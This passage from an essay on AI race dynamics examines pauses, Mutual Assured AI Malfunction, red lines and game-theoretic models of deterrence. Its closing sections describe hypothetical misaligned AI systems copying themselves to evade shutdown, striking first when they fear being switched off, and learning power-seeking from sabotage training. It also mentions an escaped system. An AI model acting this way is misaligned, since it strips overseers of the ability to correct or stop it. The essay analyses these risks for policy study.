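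These objections weaken the case for the proposed limits more than the case for the exchange. Two companies can learn something about each other's willingness to cooperate by publishing an imperfect measure, but a limit needs a measure that tracks the danger.

### Whether a race leaves time

GRIT takes time, and AI progress may leave little of it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68. That drop would take eleven months at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the recent one.

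If each exchange took twelve days, as the exchange of figures did, ten of them would take four months. Loss would fall by about 0.05 in that time, more than twice the width of Pachocki's range. The recent rate is uncertain, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text for its measurements, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. But even at half that rate, loss would fall by more than the width of the range over the ten exchanges. A few larger steps, as in 1991, might suit AI better than ten small ones.

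A temporary pause would be a better step than another disclosure. A developer could announce that it will stop its largest training runs for 30 days, let outside evaluators confirm this, and offer to extend the pause by 60 days if its main rival also stops. At the recent rate of progress, it would forgo a reduction in loss of about 0.013 during the first 30 days. It could resume training if nobody replied. Unlike an unfinished monitoring system, the pause would also help before the sequence was complete, since each month in which both leaders stopped would give researchers another month to work on safety.

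Governments might not help to extend such a pause. Condon reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Competition law might also be an obstacle. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Separate announcements may be safer than a signed agreement, but publicly inviting competitors to slow down could still attract regulators' attention.

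A pause by the two leading developers also gains only as much time as their lead over everyone else. If a third developer is three months behind and keeps training, it will catch up in three months and move ahead if the pause continues. It might join the pause if the leaders' restraint convinces it that they won't exploit it for pausing too. If it would rather win the race, more concessions will only make winning easier.

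## Deterrence of a single actor

A threat may deter a rival that would rather win than accept concessions. If another government can find and disable a dangerous project, the harm no longer depends on one actor alone, because the project succeeds only if that government fails to notice it or decides not to intervene.

Stopping a project is closer to a best-shot problem than a weakest-link one. A training cap needs every leading developer to comply, but one government with good intelligence and effective means of sabotage might deter a project by itself.

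*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an action more likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally against a possible invasion. Punishment threatens a consequence, such as economic sanctions, that makes the action a bad choice even if it succeeds.

### How likely failure has to be

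Suppose a government is considering a secret project to build a superintelligence. Success is worth 100 to it, the status quo is worth 0, and it loses 50 if its rivals stop the project. If q is the chance that they detect and stop it, the project's expected value is

100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q.

The threat deters the government only if the project's expected value is negative, so q, the probability that rivals stop the project, has to exceed two thirds. If rivals detect 80% of such projects and stop 80% of the ones they detect, they stop 64% overall. The project is then still worth 4 on average, and the government goes ahead. If the detection and stopping rates are equal, each has to be about 82% to deter the government.

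More generally, if success is worth G, the status quo is worth S, and failure costs L, the threat works only if

q > (G − S)/(G + L).

| Change to the example | Necessary q | Does a q of 64% deter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No |
| Success is worth 1,000 | 95% | No |
| The status quo is worth −20, because a rival is likely to win | 80% | No |
| Failure costs only 5 | 95% | No |
| Failure costs 100, because rivals also impose sanctions | 50% | Yes |

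Denial raises q, and punishment raises L. Punishment has an unusual weakness here. A government that succeeds in building a superintelligence may be too powerful to punish, so rivals can count on punishing only the projects they stop.

A second rival can strengthen deterrence considerably. If two rivals each have an independent 64% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one does is 87%, which is enough to deter a government that values success at 300. But each rival may hope the other will take the risk of attacking, as with other best-shot goods.

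Deterrence also requires that rivals not attack governments that hold back. If rivals would attack an innocent government by mistake 20% of the time, holding back is worth −10 instead of 0, and the necessary q rises from 67% to 73%. Extra rivals bring back the unilateralist's curse. If each of five rivals has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

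### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterring AI projects comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Their argument has five premises:

1. A government with sole control of a superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, for example by locating their nuclear submarines or building a missile defence that stops everything they launch.
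2. If the government lost control of the system instead, that would also threaten its rivals' survival.
3. Rivals can therefore be expected to act against the project, and they have the means to disable it.
4. The government can't protect the project at a reasonable cost.
5. Governments understand all this, so they expect sabotage before such a project is complete.

The means of deterrence form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the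 site during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers but needs maintenance. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The precedent for that agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable. They also suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that protect secrets, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake.

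A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable a project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, with punishment only at the highest level of escalation.

Wildeford and Delaney dispute the first premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They point out that China has been only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal the leading models, and that nuclear weapons might survive even an AI-enabled first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If a recursion made research ten times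 as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

Even if the first premise were wrong, the second would still give rivals a reason to act, because it doesn't require anyone to win. But governments have to believe in the danger before they will risk a conflict over it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experienced it.

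### Red lines

A threat needs a red line, an action that triggers the response. According to MIRI, rivals must be able to communicate the line clearly and monitor whether anyone crosses it, and nobody should be able to do the dangerous thing without crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion.

MIRI objects that this line comes very late. Rivals would have to notice the recursion, decide what to do, and disable the project before it produced a superintelligence. If that took four months, they could stop a year-long recursion but not a ten-week one. A developer can also approach the line gradually by letting each new model take over a little more of the research, so that no single step seems to justify an attack.

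Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months or years under most projections, and that red lines don't have to be precise. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly which attacks would bring a military response. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless.

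The point about ambiguity is convincing for a sudden attack, because the victim of a blackout knows that something has happened. It is less convincing for a gradual process that is already under way. Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research AI does, and a rival watching that percentage rise steadily has no obvious moment to act.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily, and rivals would have more time to respond. But an earlier line also prevents many harmless uses of AI, so governments would have more reason to resist it.

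### What rivals can observe

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may be watching the wrong things. They can see chips and data centres fairly easily but may miss better algorithms. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model developed with much less infrastructure than American companies used. Progress may also come too quickly to track, or be spread over many laboratories and sites. A government that spies on a project to assess its danger may also steal the knowledge to build its own.

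False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of suspicious projects are genuine attempts at superintelligence, and a government recognises 80% of these but also raises an alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, about 81% would be correct.

Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each side fears the other is about to attack and decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they regard this as a problem with any race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, governments would still fear each other and would have fewer agreed ways to limit a conflict.

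MIRI considers this defence circular because, under MAIM, governments use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need the inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Governments could avoid this by beginning with espionage, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider easy at present because most AI laboratories have poor security. That may be enough to start with, though a serious attempt at superintelligence would probably be much better protected.

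### Whether the threat is credible

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In exercises Abecassis took part in, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

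Sabotage that only delays a project is a poor deterrent. If the project still succeeded later and was worth 60 instead of 100, the government would start it even if sabotage were certain.

In a related objection quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a government loses about as much by giving up its project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. If so, L is zero in the condition above, and the threat works only if failure is certain. The objection is somewhat too pessimistic, because a failed project also wastes the money spent on it. But the waste may be small if the data centres survive and can serve ordinary customers.

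Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent the project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if the threats apply mainly to the riskiest ones. Fortifying the project would also reveal the government's intentions. These benefits are a reason to slow an opponent down, but they don't show that it will be deterred.

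The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose it would lose 100 units if its opponent succeeded, an attack would stop a genuine attempt 80% of the time, and the expected loss from escalation is 30 units. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the attempt is genuine exceeds 37.5%. With a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm is correct only 30% of the time, so the rival won't attack and its threat isn't credible. It would attack if the false-alarm rate were 1%.

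Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target of sabotage can make escalation more dangerous for the attacker. In 2018, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that took this seriously might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. They suggest that the United States, instead of accepting MAIM, could threaten massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centres, and hide its research progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

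### Escalation

If sabotage alone is too weak to deter, governments may turn to punishment. MIRI expects that effective threats would have to include targets unrelated to AI, which would make an uncontrolled conflict more likely.

Better security could have the same effect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that a well-funded project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair its own weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. It isn't clear whether defenders or attackers will gain more from AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardest simulated network suggests that attackers are gaining too, although nobody was defending that network.

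Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the government seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that its rivals are defending themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, as happened with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

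Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of war may therefore be most credible when little time is left to carry it out.

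Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the need for large data centres, eventually leaving rivals with no obvious target. They still consider deterrence worth studying because it could allow more time for safety research and negotiation.

### Does fear of a shared catastrophe stop a race?

MAIM would be less necessary if governments held back because they feared the catastrophe itself. Formal models disagree about whether they would.

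#### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, this fear has no effect on the race. Each developer compares leading with following. In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise costs both developers 100. If the prize is V and the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

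leader: 0.8V − 20 − 10

follower: −20.

The expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds 12.5, well below the earlier threshold of 37.5 at which the leader expects to gain overall. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 14 but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 20 by following.

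A worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes at which developers deploy despite expecting to lose. If the loss from ruin were 1,000 instead of 100, developers would still deploy for any prize above 12.5, but they would expect to lose unless the prize exceeded 262.5. The problem is worse when a developer believes it is more careful than its rival. With a loss from ruin of 100, a developer that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at only 70% will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. For similar reasons, a limited disaster is unlikely to slow the race unless it leads to new rules, according to the paper.

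These results depend on the assumption that waiting doesn't make anyone safer, because the rival will deploy instead. Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The paper's remedies change what the leader or follower receives. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize, nobody would deploy until the prize reached 62.5, the planner's threshold in the earlier example. A liability of 200 for the leader if its deployment failed would have the same effect. A threat of sabotage with an expected loss of 40 to the leader would also have this effect, because this loss, unlike the catastrophe, falls only on the developer that goes first.

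#### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

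Let s be the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, let σ measure uncertainty about who will win, and let R be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ))R/(1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, a state does best to pause only when

C ≥ sW(e^((1−s)/σ) − 1)R/(1 − s) − 1.

The table shows outcomes for different values of C. Uncertainty σ is 0.2 in the third row and 0.1 in the others. In the last row, the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

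| Situation | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the leading state pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | – | Above 8.86 |
| Equal states, safe defeat worth 0.3 | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | – | Above 5.91 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | – | Above 2.16 |
| One state well ahead, winner takes all | Below 1.35 | – | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

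In the first row, a mutual pause becomes stable once each state considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A mutual race is also stable until that ratio reaches 8.86, so between the two values the states are in an assurance game and need some reason to trust each other. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

The catastrophe is shared in both models, but it affects the decision only in the second, where a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely. The two models therefore describe different beliefs about the rival. A state's restraint achieves little if the rival is sure to deploy an equally dangerous system, but restraint can be worthwhile if the rival might also hold back or might lose to a careful developer. In a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint can likewise be stable if the states choose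 before the race begins and the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses can still win. In the first row, it has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival of equal ability. A real moratorium that stopped all work on superintelligence would leave it with little or no chance, so it would need a stronger reason to pause than it does in the model. The model also includes only two states, which choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a stable pause less likely.

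They argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are better evidence about researchers and the public than about the leaders who would have to decide. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

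#### Adding a threat to a moratorium

A fairly weak threat could protect a pause. In the first row, both states race if C is 1. Against a rival that pauses, racing is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50. If sabotage or sanctions were expected to reduce the racing state's payoff by 0.08, neither state would want to leave a mutual pause. It would take an expected reduction of 0.22 to make a state pause while its rival was racing, so a threat can more easily preserve a pause than end a race.

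Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with simpler payoffs. The usual case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They argue that racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, and that a mutual race is worth only 1, because it is so dangerous. With these payoffs, racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but it is no better than not racing if the rival doesn't race. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so they can't show how strong a threat would have to be.

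### Is there a race to deter?

Threats could also start the race they are meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race, China might overtake the United States, the two countries might go to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and trace most talk of a race to Americans, including technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. If the United States acts as though it is racing, China may decide it has to race too.

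Public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese project. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, a threat should come with a clear promise to leave ordinary AI development alone. They also recommend sharing safety research with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system, so one country can usefully share such research without waiting for a treaty.

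### Whom deterrence misses

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect MAIM to deter terrorists. They rely on it to influence the superpowers' intentions. To limit what less predictable groups can do, they want governments to track chips, protect model weights and add safeguards to models.

Hidden groups are hard to deter because they have little reason to expect to be found. If a group has a 5% chance of being detected and stopped, and success is worth 100 to it, the penalty for failure would have to exceed 1,900 on the same scale to deter it. A small group working with a downloaded model has no large data centre for a satellite to find, and destroying its computers doesn't remove copies of the model that other people hold.

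The threat of retaliation does not deter an actor with nothing to lose, even one that is easy to find. If failure would leave the actor no worse off than giving up, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A group that wants to die for its cause may even welcome retaliation. Denial can still protect people by making such a group's attack fail, but it does not change the group's mind.

Threats can only partly deter accidents. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so there was no such decision for a threat to change. Threats can still discourage a government or company from running a project in which a serious accident is likely, but they come too late once the system has escaped. The strongest reason to aim threats at an intelligence recursion is that it may be dangerous whatever its developers intend.

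A misaligned AI system may not respond to threats the way a government does. If it has copied itself to other computers, an attack on one data centre is little threat to it. If it does care about being shut down, a threat could make it act sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible standoff in which people fear that an AI system will take control and the system expects them to shut it down. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

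Deterrence might also make misaligned systems more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that governments would want AI systems that could watch and sabotage their rivals and resist sabotage themselves. Training systems to do this could encourage them to seek power, although governments would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway.
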